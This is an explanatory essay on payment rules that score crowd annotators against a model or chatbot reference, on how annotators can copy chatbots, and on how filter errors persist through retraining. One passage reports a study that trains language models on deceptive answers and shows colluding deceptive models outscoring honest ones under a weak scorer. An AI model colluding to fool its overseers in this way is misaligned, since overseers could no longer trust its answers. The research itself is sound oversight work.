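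Liu and Chen's main theorem applies when there are enough labels and the relation between comments and true labels is "learnable", meaning that some family of classifiers of limited complexity contains one that beats random guessing overall and does no worse than guessing on either label. They conclude that honest reporting is then a strict equilibrium, so an annotator who expects everyone else to be honest earns less by doing anything else. In an extension, the newspaper can also make careful reading worth the effort by multiplying all the scores by a large enough factor.

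The rule also removes the equilibrium in which everyone always gives the same answer, which survives under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If everyone marks every comment "not toxic", the estimated error rates are 100% on toxic comments and zero on harmless ones. These add up to 100%, so the denominator of the corrected loss is zero. The newspaper then switches to a backup rule that penalises agreement with a randomly chosen colleague. Under that rule, anyone who starts marking comments "toxic" gains, so marking everything "not toxic" is not an equilibrium.

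Training a separate classifier for every annotator would take a lot of computing, so Liu and Chen suggest splitting the annotators at random into two groups and training one classifier on each group's labels. Each classifier then scores the other group.

### When one label is rare

With 0-1 loss, agreeing with the classifier pays 1/0.7, or about 1.43, more than disagreeing, whichever label the classifier predicts. The correction changes the annotator's average pay but not which label pays better on a given comment, so the incentive is the same as under a flat bonus for matching, which Liu and Chen also propose as a simpler version of their rule.

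The theorem has a gap. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic and annotators have the same error rates as before. An annotator will think 270 comments are toxic, 90 correctly and 180 by mistake. Even a perfect classifier will disagree on those 180, so the annotator does better by marking all 270 "not toxic". Someone who marks every comment "not toxic" averages about 0.13 per comment, while an honest annotator averages zero.

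All of Liu and Chen's stated conditions can hold in this example, so the theorem also needs annotators to expect the classifier to agree with them more often than not, whichever label they believe is right. This condition is easy to meet when 40% of comments are toxic, because three quarters of the comments that the annotator thinks are toxic really are. For a newspaper where one comment in ten is toxic, the rule could discourage annotators from giving the "toxic" labels that the newspaper needs.

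Liu and Chen's *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (2018) includes a remedy, a rule that pays more for matches on the rarer label. If the newspaper knew the true labels, a match would earn 1 divided by that label's share of all comments, or 10 points for "toxic" and 1.11 for "not toxic". On the 270 comments that the annotator thinks are toxic, honest labels would earn 900 points and "not toxic" labels would earn 200.

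Surrogate scoring rules achieve the same result on average when the reference answer is sometimes wrong, provided its error rates are known. The correction has the same form as before but uses the reference answer's error rates instead of the annotators'. If a classifier mislabels 10% of toxic comments and 10% of non-toxic ones, a "toxic" label earns 11.25 points for a match and loses 1.25 for a mismatch, while a "not toxic" label earns 1.25 or loses 0.14. On average, this classifier labels 99 of the 270 comments "toxic" and 171 "not toxic". Honest "toxic" labels then earn 99 × 11.25 − 171 × 1.25 = 900 points and switching to "not toxic" earns 200, the same as with the true labels.

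The correction makes payments more variable. If the reference answer is wrong on 45% of each kind of comment, the difference in pay between a match and a mismatch is ten times what it would be with the true labels. The average payment is still right, but an annotator who labels only a few comments could earn far more or less than that.

When nobody knows the error rates, Liu and Chen use another randomly chosen annotator's label as the reference answer and estimate the rates from the labels themselves. They give each item to three people and count how often one, two and three annotators choose the same label. With the three-way count, they can distinguish honest annotators from people who report the opposite. In the example with 40% toxic comments, three honest annotators would all mark a comment "toxic" 29.6% of the time. Three annotators who mislabel 94% of toxic comments and 76% of the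 others would do so 26.3% of the time.

They tested this method on seven datasets of human judgments with known answers. In one, 20 people answered 90 questions about the prices of artworks, each with one of two possible answers. When one of those answers was correct, participants were wrong 61% of the time, and the method estimated 57%. In a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 people, its scores were also close to participants' true accuracy scores. These results are encouraging because the method had no access to the correct answers. But the supporting theory, as restated in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), guarantees unbiased scores only under specific assumptions and as the numbers of forecasters and questions grow.

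### Learning what to pay

*Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2018) uses an algorithm to find out by trial and error how large the bonus should be. The method infers the true labels from everyone's reports by repeatedly drawing plausible sets of labels. It doesn't train a classifier on the text of the comments. An annotator's score on a comment is the share of draws that match their label. Pay is a base amount plus a multiple of the score minus one half, and the algorithm adjusts the multiple after each round.

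Hu and colleagues prove that, with enough tasks and accurate enough annotators, an annotator does best by working carefully and honestly if the others do too. The payment multiple has to exceed the cost of effort divided by the difference between a careful annotator's accuracy and 50%. If careful annotators are right 90% of the time and care costs 0.02 per label, a multiple above 0.05 is enough.

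Their experiments used ten simulated annotators and 100 tasks per round. Each payment method was scored by the requester's benefit from accurate labels minus the payments. When the annotators always chose whatever paid best, the learning algorithm scored 27.2, slightly less than the 27.6 from the best fixed multiple. When they learned gradually what paid best, the algorithm scored 15.7, against 11.7 for the best fixed multiple and 11.5 for Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with its own best fixed multiple. The best of 16,384 payment schedules scored 17.5, but a real requester could not try them out. Adjusting pay therefore helps most when annotators are still learning what pays best. But each simulated annotator was equally likely to be right on every task, so the experiments do not show what happens when people find the same items hard.

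Hu and colleagues also replaced part of a real dataset with random labels. Two standard methods for inferring accuracy from labels alone then overestimated the accuracy of the combined labels by up to 45 percentage points, so a requester using them could have mistaken random guessing for competent work. Hu and colleagues' own method was much less biased, especially when most of the labels were random.

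Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, offer a more general way to base payments on a model. They train the model to distinguish pairs of reports on the same task from pairs on different tasks. Annotators earn more when their reports help the model do this, because such reports carry information about what other people saw. Garbling a report cannot increase that information. On average, a poorly trained model can underestimate the information but not overestimate it. The method works for numerical answers as well as yes/no labels. However, it rewards any information that annotators share, and Schoenebeck and Yu mention research on people who coordinate on something easier to observe, such as an essay's grammar instead of its correctness.

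### Testing the assumptions

The estimates of annotators' error rates assume that annotators make mistakes independently, but with the coded insult from the previous section, they would tend to miss the same comments. Suppose 400 of 1,000 comments are toxic, including 100 that contain the insult. Annotators recognise 95% of the ordinary toxic comments but only 5% of the coded ones, and they wrongly flag 10% of the harmless comments. They therefore miss 27.5% of toxic comments overall. Because the shared misses make pairs of annotators match more often, Liu and Chen's two equations would put the miss rate at about 17% and the rate of false flags at about 3%.

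The method also underestimated error rates in the human data. In Liu and Chen's dataset on skin lesions, participants' true error rates were 29% and 43%, but the method estimated 13% and 29%. Shared mistakes are a plausible explanation, since some lesions mislead almost everybody, but the published figures don't establish the cause.

The newspaper also has to know what share of comments is toxic. In the earlier example, where the error rates are 10% and 20%, a newspaper that believed the share was 35% instead of 40% would estimate the rates at about 5% and 23%. Even this modest error is hard to avoid without paying for many expert labels, since a random sample of about 370 comments would determine the share only to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Liu and Chen's later method requires knowing only which label is more common. It needs this because honest annotators can produce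 the same pattern of labels when 40% of comments are toxic as contrary annotators do when 60% are.

A classifier can meet the learnability requirement by beating guessing on both labels and still fail systematically on some comments. If the newspaper's filter uses only the words of a comment, it cannot learn that "nice work, genius" is an insult in one thread and sincere thanks in another. More labels will bring it closer to the best filter that uses only the comment's words, but it still won't match the judgment of someone who has read the thread.

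The corrected loss removes the effect of annotators' random mistakes but not this bias. If the filter misses a toxic comment, an honest annotator averages −1 on it under the payments in the table, while marking it "not toxic" earns 0.286. Surrogate scoring rules have the same weakness. They can correct for a filter that misses 10% of toxic comments, but they treat the misses as random and still pay annotators to agree with the filter on any miss the annotators can foresee.

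With numerical ratings, annotators can earn more by matching a predictable bias in the model. If a comment's true severity is 10 and the model predicts 12 on average, the expected squared gap between an honest annotator's rating and the model's is the annotator's variance plus the model's variance plus 4. An annotator who knows about the bias can remove the 4 by rating the comment 2 points higher. At 0.16 cents per squared point, this adds 0.64 cents per comment, or 16% of the average pay in the earlier example. If the model were unbiased, the same shift would add 4 to the expected squared gap, so honest ratings would earn the most.

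Cai and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this behaviour, because it assumes that annotators choose only how hard to work. Cai and colleagues also consider ridge regression, a method that accepts some bias to make predictions more stable. The bias lowers expected pay by an unknown amount, so they add a term to the payment that cancels this reduction on average and lets people tell whether the job is worth taking. Because the extra term depends only on other annotators' ratings, it would not stop anyone from shifting their own.

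All these rules therefore require annotators not to know which way the model will err on the comment they are labeling. Liu and Chen point out that honesty cannot always be the best choice for someone who knows the reference answer, since copying it pays at least as well. The requirement is reasonable for a new filter whose predictions nobody has seen, but less so when annotators get feedback on thousands of labels or can test comments on the filter themselves.

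### What leaving out one's own labels achieves

Leaving out an annotator's own labels serves the same purpose as CROWDLAB's held-out predictions. A classifier trained on those labels could memorise them, and then careful annotators and those who click at random could both match it. Hu and colleagues include the annotator's own label when they infer the true labels. This matters less in their experiments, where up to ten people label the same task, than it would for a newspaper that buys one label per comment.

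The exclusion has to cover everything that affects an annotator's pay, including the estimated error rates and the size of the bonus. Studying repeated tasks, Liu and Chen observe that returning workers might deliberately do poor work to convince the requester that good work requires a bigger bonus. They therefore split workers into two groups and set each group's rewards using data from the other. A newspaper that regularly retrains its filter would have to keep the groups separate across rounds. Otherwise, a person's labels from this month could help train the filter that scores them next month.

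When a payment rule leaves out an annotator's own labels, the score must still be related to what the annotator saw. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tests AI-assisted methods for research in economic theory, describes a failed attempt to reward honest grading. One of the methods produced a leave-one-out score that was independent of the grader's own observation, and the method's internal reviewer rejected it. Graders gain nothing by reporting what they see if the score is unrelated to it. A good reference model avoids this problem because its prediction and the annotator's label both depend on the same comment.

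Splitting people into groups also helps little if the groups share a source of mistakes. One person could have an account in each group, or members of both groups could copy from the same chatbot. To address copying, *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a scoring method that accounts for an outside source of information.

The coded insult causes the same problem even when nobody copies. If most annotators miss it, the classifier will miss it too, no matter whose labels are left out of training. Under the payments in the table, an annotator who knows the insult then loses 1.143 for each coded comment they correctly mark "toxic", while the others earn 0.286 for marking it "not toxic".

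## How paid annotators respond to a model reference

An annotator who earns a bonus for matching the filter does best to give whichever label the filter is more likely to give. Let π be the annotator's own probability that a comment is toxic, *a* the chance that the filter flags toxic comments of this kind, and *b* the chance that it flags harmless ones. The filter then marks the comment "toxic" with probability

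π*a* + (1 − π)*b*,

and "toxic" is the better-paid label whenever this is above one half. An honest annotator marks a comment "toxic" whenever π is above one half. The two policies always coincide if the filter is equally accurate on toxic and harmless comments and right more than half the time. Someone who knows only that the filter is right on 90% of comments, whatever they contain, can therefore do no better than to be honest.

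Suppose instead that the filter catches 70% of toxic comments and flags 5% of harmless ones. Answering "toxic" now pays better only if the annotator is at least 69% sure that the comment is toxic. For a coded insult that the filter never catches, *a* is zero, and an annotator who answers "toxic" loses the bonus even if certain.

Annotator A from the earlier example, who knew the insult, matched the filter on 884 of 1,000 comments and was right on 980. If A learns about the filter's blind spot and marks every coded comment "not toxic", A matches the filter on 982 and is right on 882. At five cents a match, A earns $4.90 more for labels that are about ten percentage points less accurate.

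The bonus can also discourage reading, because anyone who can predict the filter fairly well at a glance gains little from a closer look.

### Learning, skimming and copying

Feedback on pay can reveal which insults the filter misses. Suppose A initially assumes that the filter catches 90% of insults, and sees after each comment whether it earned the bonus. If that assumption were right, A would lose the bonus for flagging three coded comments in a row only one time in a thousand, so three such losses are strong evidence that the filter misses coded insults. If one comment in ten is coded, A would have that evidence after about 30 comments. Even an annotator who isn't cynical may reasonably conclude, after repeatedly losing money for flagging a phrase, that the newspaper doesn't count it as toxic.

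The newspaper could slow this learning by reporting only a weekly match rate. Annotators would then have to guess why their pay had fallen, and data workers already complain about unclear evaluation. Liu and Chen's proofs don't account for this kind of learning, because each worker in their model gets only one item.

Annotators can skim without feedback if they can guess reasonably well how filters work. If the filter uses only a comment's words, an annotator who scans for rude words may predict its output better than one who reads the whole thread. Annotators comparing chatbot answers could use length in the same way.

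An annotator can also copy another model's answers. Suppose the newspaper's reference is a language model, the annotator copies a chatbot, and each is right on 90% of comments. If the chatbot makes seven in ten of the reference's mistakes, the two agree on 94% of comments, whereas an annotator who makes no mistakes agrees with the reference on 90%. Models from the same company tend to share more errors, so the best chatbot to copy would often be one from the company that made the reference. Keeping a new filter's predictions secret doesn't help much against someone who can query a similar model.

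### When everyone follows the same rule of thumb

Liu and Chen's payment rule uses a classifier trained on other people's labels. Under this rule, everyone giving the same label to every comment is not an equilibrium. But in their model, a report can depend only on the label the annotator has in mind, or on chance. Real annotators also see the comment and can base their labels on something irrelevant in it. Liu and Chen don't analyse that case, but their equations are enough to work out the outcome.

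Suppose everyone marks a comment "toxic" if it has more than 40 words. Suppose also that 40% of comments are that long, and that the newspaper knows 40% of comments are toxic. Two annotators who label the same comment always match. The newspaper then looks for error rates *r*₊ and *r*₋ that satisfy

0.4[*r*₊² + (1 − *r*₊)²] + 0.6[*r*₋² + (1 − *r*₋)²] = 1

0.4*r*₊ + 0.6(1 − *r*₋) = 0.6.

Each square bracket is at most 1, and equals 1 only if the error rate in it is 0 or 1. That leaves four combinations of error rates. The second equation rules out all except *r*₊ = *r*₋ = 0, so the newspaper concludes that its annotators never make mistakes.

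With error rates of zero, the corrected loss is the ordinary loss. Training on these labels produces a classifier that separates long comments from short ones, if it can use length as a feature. Before any fixed sum is added, a match now pays 0 and a mismatch −1. Everyone who follows the length rule gets 0 on every comment, the maximum. Honest annotators also averaged 0 in the earlier example, but they had to read the comments, and the classifier had to be perfect.

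An annotator who starts reading carefully earns less. If length has nothing to do with toxicity, a perfect annotator disagrees with the length rule on 48% of comments and averages −0.48. Following the length rule is therefore an equilibrium in which the newspaper pays its top rate for labels unrelated to toxicity. Liu and Chen's backup rule, which penalises agreement, isn't triggered, because it applies when the estimated error rates add up to 100% and here they add up to zero. Their simpler rule, a flat bonus for matching the classifier, fails in the same way.

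If each annotator misapplies the length rule on a random 2% of comments, the equations give error rates of 2%. Most requesters would be suspicious of perfect agreement, but these rates look like those of an excellent team.

Knowing the share of toxic comments gives some protection. If only 30% of comments have more than 40 words, no error rates satisfy both equations, and Liu and Chen's rule gives everyone a very low score. But annotators could choose a different cut-off, and Liu and Chen assume that annotators know the share too.

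Strangers on a platform are unlikely to settle on word count as a shared labeling rule, but a popular chatbot gives them one without any coordination. A reasonably good chatbot will also mark about the right share of comments "toxic". If it marks 38% instead of 40%, the equations still have a solution as long as two people who ask about the same comment get different answers at least 4% of the time.

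A few copiers would do little harm. Liu and Chen argue that the classifier still approaches the best one available if the number of dishonest annotators grows more slowly than the number of labels.

### How many annotators use chatbots?

Early estimates of language model use among crowd workers were high. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used a text classifier and keystroke logs to estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task, as Xu and Malkin report in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). Summarising is an obvious use for a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to simpler tasks.

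In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin posted the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and recruited about 50 people on each. They suspected a participant of using a chatbot if the participant admitted it, both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or pasted something for every written question. At least one of these applied to 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect wider problems with the platform, since 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which can be a sign of coordinated accounts.

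When the researchers blocked copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of them may still have used a chatbot. A new problem also appeared, as 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Chatbot use is hard to spot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that they attributed to a chatbot. The signs they mentioned most often were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a chatbot took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Pasting and writing style don't help detect chatbot use in labelling tasks, because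 an annotator who asks a chatbot whether a comment is toxic only has to click a button to enter the answer.

The most direct measurement gives a much lower figure. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model then checked whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in any conversation that took place during a task. It agreed with a human reader on 88% of a sample of 100 tasks.

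About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT in this way at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved such use, and the rate did not rise over time. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers, which Prolific's chatbot detector doesn't check. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. Where the instructions visibly prohibited AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded decision.

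The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which would tend to raise the figure. The submissions were for research studies, and commercial labelling may differ.

A rate of 1% is reassuring for a newspaper that pays a flat fee on a platform like Prolific, but it is a poor forecast for one that pays for agreement with a model. Researchers approved nearly everything these workers submitted, so the workers had little to gain from giving the answer a model would give. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in better-paid studies, even after allowing for task length. People may copy more when more money is at stake, but this correlation can't establish that.

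### Paying for what a chatbot can't supply

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) designed a score for crowds in which some people copy. They distinguish an annotator's considered judgment, which takes careful work, from a cheap signal, which the annotator can report instead with little effort, such as a chatbot's answer or the length of a comment. These signals undermine ordinary peer prediction because annotators who report them can agree with one another more often than annotators who report considered judgments. The same problem motivates Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's case for spot checks.

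They propose that the requester collect the low-effort signal too. The newspaper asks a chatbot to label the comments and sorts them into two groups by the chatbot's label. Within each group, an annotator gains a point if their label for a comment matches a randomly chosen colleague's label for the same comment, and loses a point if it matches the colleague's label for a different comment in the group. The final score averages many such draws and weights each group by its share of all comments. For yes/no labels, this amounts to applying Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction for chance within each group.

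In this example, the chatbot marks 100 comments "not toxic", but 20 of them contain the coded insult. Careful annotators who know the insult recognise it 90% of the time, independently of one another, and never flag the other 80 comments. The table compares a careful annotator with one who copies the chatbot, when their colleague is careful.

| Annotator | Matches the chatbot | Agrees with colleague on the same comment | Agrees with colleague across different comments | Score in this group |
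|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 82% | 96.4% | 70.5% | 0.26 |
| Copies the chatbot | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0 |

A bonus for matching the chatbot would put the copier 18 points ahead of the careful annotator. Zhang and colleagues' score reverses the order because it discounts the chatbot's answer instead of using it as the answer key. The newspaper already has the chatbot's labels, so it gains nothing by buying them again. The careful annotator agrees with the chatbot on 82 comments and loses nothing simply for agreeing.

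The score measures what a person adds to the chatbot's answer, not honesty or effort. A careful annotator who has never heard the coded insult marks all 100 comments "not toxic" and scores zero, the same as an annotator who copies the chatbot.

The newspaper's chatbot also has to resemble the one that annotators copy. Suppose two people copy a different chatbot that recognises 16 of the 20 coded comments. They always agree with each other and score 0.27 as a pair, slightly more than two careful annotators.

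Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every strategy an annotator might use, including reading a comment and combining their own opinion with a chatbot's. It assumes that the requester's model label contains nearly all the information about the truth that an annotator's chatbot label does. It also assumes that, given the truth and the requester's label, different annotators' chatbot labels are nearly independent of one another.

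The weaker guarantee covers only "naive" strategies, in which people answer some items honestly and copy or guess on the rest. It assumes that, among items with the same label from the requester, two people's considered judgments are more closely related than two chatbot labels, or a chatbot label and a person's judgment.

The researchers tested these assumptions on two collections of human labels. In the first, five Mechanical Turk workers per comment had judged whether 3,459 social media comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, Prolific workers had rated which answer they preferred in 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, with two ordinary annotators and two experts per pair. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled every item three times. Two of the three labels stood in for those of two copiers, and the third for the requester's own sample.

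The assumptions behind the stronger guarantee failed. Even repeated answers from the same model remained related after conditioning on a third. The weaker assumption held when the requester used the same model as the copier, except for GPT-4 on the preference data, where two copies of GPT-4's ratings were still more closely related than two people's (0.256 against 0.225 on the researchers' measure). The method should therefore catch people who copy or guess. It may not catch an annotator who reads the comment and combines their own judgment with a chatbot's answer, and Zhang and colleagues think that detecting this may require many verified answers.

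### How well the score finds copiers

No dataset records who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters. Some copied a model, some guessed at random in proportion to how common each label was, and others gave the most common label 90% of the time and otherwise guessed. Each type made up between zero and 20% of the crowd. The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen real annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

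| Task and copied model | Plain agreement | Chance-corrected, no conditioning | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness, GPT-4 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness, GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity, GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity, Mistral | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Preferences, GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Preferences, GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
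| Preferences, Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

On the preference data, conditioning helped most against cheaters who copied GPT-4, raising the figure from 0.70 to 0.85. It also made bad results rarer. Without conditioning, the score got 0.43 or less in a tenth of the simulations, so in those it tended to rank cheaters above real annotators. With conditioning, the lowest tenth got 0.77 or less. Before conditioning, GPT-4's ratings were more closely related to people's ratings than two experts' ratings were to each other, so a copier could pass for an unusually good annotator.

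The good result came in the same setting where the weaker assumption failed. This is probably because the assumption failed for pairs of copiers, and copiers never made up more than a fifth of the crowd. The score usually compared a copier with a real person, and the assumption held for those pairs. The good result may therefore not hold in a crowd made up mostly of copiers.

On the three comment-labelling tasks, conditioning on GPT-4 added only one or two points, so the newspaper would gain little from it if its annotators copied that model. The gain was larger when annotators copied Mistral, and largest when they copied Phi to judge hatefulness, where conditioning raised the figure from 0.67 to 0.85. For preferences, the much older Dawid-Skene method did better than conditioning against people who copied GPT-3.5 or Phi, probably because those models' ratings differed so much from people's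 that the copiers stood out anyway.

The requester doesn't need to know which chatbot annotators use. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score for each likely model and keeping the lowest result, since an annotator who copies a model should do badly on at least one of them. This worked well in a test where each cheater copied one of two models. The requester also doesn't have to run the model on every item, because model labels for half of the items were usually enough to beat the unconditioned score.

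Even a figure of 0.85 means a cheater outscores a real annotator in about 15% of pairs. Some people may score low because they got harder items, and some of the "real" annotators may have been careless or copied answers themselves. A low score is therefore weak grounds for withholding pay, though it is a good reason to review the annotator's work.

The method also assumes that human judgment is the standard. When a chatbot is right and annotators share a mistake, they are paid for the mistake because the score counts it as information the chatbot lacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which has grown as models have overtaken crowd workers at simple labelling. The score is better suited to questions about what people prefer or find insulting than to questions of fact.

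### Using a weak model to measure information

A model can also help score answers without supplying its own. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models, which take the place of the annotators. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in log probability. Informative answers should score well because they make other answers easier to predict.

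In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. A model about one-sixtieth its size assigned the scores without access to the correct answers. This method recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

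Their theorems don't cover collusion. In groups of four participants scored by a 7-billion-parameter model, deceptive answers got higher scores than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller scoring model, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, which is discouraging for judgments like the newspaper's.

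## How a model's errors return through its training labels

The labels that the newspaper buys this month will train the filter that scores next month's annotators. If the bonus leads some annotators to mark the coded insult "not toxic" and others to leave for better-paid work, that filter will learn from fewer labels that mark the insult as toxic.

The filter's mistake can return to its training labels because annotators change their answers or because the newspaper ends up with different annotators. The second can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose 60 of the newspaper's 100 annotators know the insult and miss it 2% of the time, while the other 40 miss it 95% of the time. Together they mislabel 39% of the comments that contain it. Every month the newspaper replaces the ten people who agree least with its current filter. Annotators who know the insult get the lowest scores, like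 annotator A earlier, so all ten come from that group, but only six of their ten replacements know the insult. After three months, 48 annotators know it, and the workforce mislabels just over half of the comments that contain it, even though no one has changed an answer.

If the newspaper later ends the bonus, people who were conforming can go back to giving their own opinion, but the people it dropped will not come back by themselves. The newspaper may not know what it lost when they left.

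### How long a mistake lasts

A simple model, limited to coded comments, shows how slowly the loop corrects itself. The current filter gets a share *m* of these comments wrong. A share *s* of annotators conform by giving each comment the filter's label. The rest label honestly and err at rate *h*. The share of wrong labels in the new training data is then *sm* + (1 − *s*)*h*.

The next filter's error depends on how it learns from those labels. It may reproduce label frequencies, so that if 62% of coded comments in the training data carry the label "not toxic", it lets through 62% of new ones. Its error is then

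*m*′ = *sm* + (1 − *s*)*h*.

Suppose 60% of annotators conform, the others err on 5% of coded comments, and the first filter misses every coded comment. The filter's error rate on these comments falls to 62%, 39% and 26% over three rounds of retraining. Each round multiplies the gap between the filter's error rate and the honest annotators' 5% by *s*, the share who conform, so the filter's error rate gradually approaches 5%. If nobody conformed, it would reach 5% after one round. With 60% conforming, it takes six rounds to get below 10%, and with 90% conforming it takes 28, which is more than two years for a newspaper that retrains monthly.

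Many classifiers instead give whichever label they consider likeliest. If such a filter can't tell one coded comment from another, it gives them all the label that most of them had in the training data. Starting from a filter that misses every coded comment, the wrong label keeps its majority when *s* + (1 − *s*)*h* is more than one half, which means

*s* > (½ − *h*) / (1 − *h*).

When honest annotators miss 5% of coded comments (*h* = 5%), the threshold is about 47%. If more annotators than that conform, the next filter again misses every coded comment, and the error never clears. If fewer conform, the error disappears after one round, because wrong labels are in the minority even when honest annotators' mistakes are included. The threshold is lower when honest annotators are less accurate. If they miss 30% of coded comments, it falls to 29%. If they miss more than half, the error persists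 even without a bonus.

### What the formulas leave out

The first formula assumes that conforming annotators can see or reproduce the filter's answer to each comment. Annotators who know only how often the filter misses the insult will choose its more likely answer, so if it misses 62% of coded comments, they mark all of them "not toxic". If 60% of annotators do this, 62% of the new labels for these comments are wrong and the filter's error rate stays at 62%, even though it accurately reproduces the label frequencies in its training data.

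Both formulas also assume that the newspaper trains only on its newest labels. If it keeps the old ones, and the original batch contained the mistake, the error falls more slowly. The table shows the filter's error on coded comments when honest annotators err 5% of the time and every batch of labels is the same size.

| Case | At the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody conforms | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
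| 60% copy the filter's answers | 100% | 62% | 39% | 26% |
| 60% copy, and the newspaper keeps all old labels | 100% | 81% | 71% | 64% |
| 60% bet on the filter's likelier answer | 100% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 60% conform, and the filter learns the majority label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formulas hold *s* and *h* constant, although *s* rises if people who disagree with the filter leave, and *h* can rise if honest annotators start to label as the filter does. The formulas also consider only the coded comments. A real filter might learn from other comments that the insult tends to appear in hostile threads, which would speed up the correction.

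### Frequencies or majorities?

Which formula fits better depends on the model and the data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated repeated retraining on a growing dataset, with some new labels coming from people and the rest from the previous model. In their example, photos show female healthcare workers who could be doctors or nurses, and the dataset has twice as many nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label would label every new photo "nurse", while a model that reproduces frequencies would label two-thirds of them "nurse" and leave the ratio unchanged.

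In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs, and the model supplied 80% of the new labels. Over 90 rounds, the share of images that the model classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. The result was much worse on a harder task, predicting gender in photos of activities such as cooking. About 70% of the human labels for these photos were "female", but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, and it still reached 95% when people supplied half of the new labels.

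Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on the added bias. If each model is at most δ more biased than its training data, the total bias added is at most δ divided by the share of new labels that come from people. With one new label in five from a person, the limit is 5δ. But the simulated human labels came from the original dataset, so the model had no influence on them. A newspaper that pays annotators for agreeing with a model can't count their labels as human when applying this limit, even if people entered all of them.

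Noise in the labels pushes a model towards the majority answer. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as more sad 65% of the time.

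The researchers then switched 3% of the correct labels to "more sad", and the network trained on them reproduced the 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time. The majority formula is therefore most worrying for comments on which annotators disagree for reasons the filter can't detect.

### People who see a model's answer

Several experiments test whether people change their labels when they see a model's suggestion. The participants aren't paid for agreeing with the model, so the experiments measure the effect of the suggestion alone.

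Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A crowd that saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested for conversations in New York. Crowds that saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Suggestions from Llama, a smaller model, had a weaker effect, and the crowd that saw them chose 65%.

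If the aided crowds would otherwise have made the same choices as the unaided one, the suggestions led them to add the label in roughly 70% to 80% of the cases where they would have left it out. That is well above the 47% threshold, although it describes majority decisions and not the share of individuals who conform. The task was also subjective, so many of the adopted labels may have been defensible. They still changed the results. Unaided crowds found only 4 excerpts in which someone based decisions on data, while crowds with text suggestions found 19. The suggestions didn't save time, perhaps because workers also had to rate them.

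*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on mistakes with a clear right answer. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, but they had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

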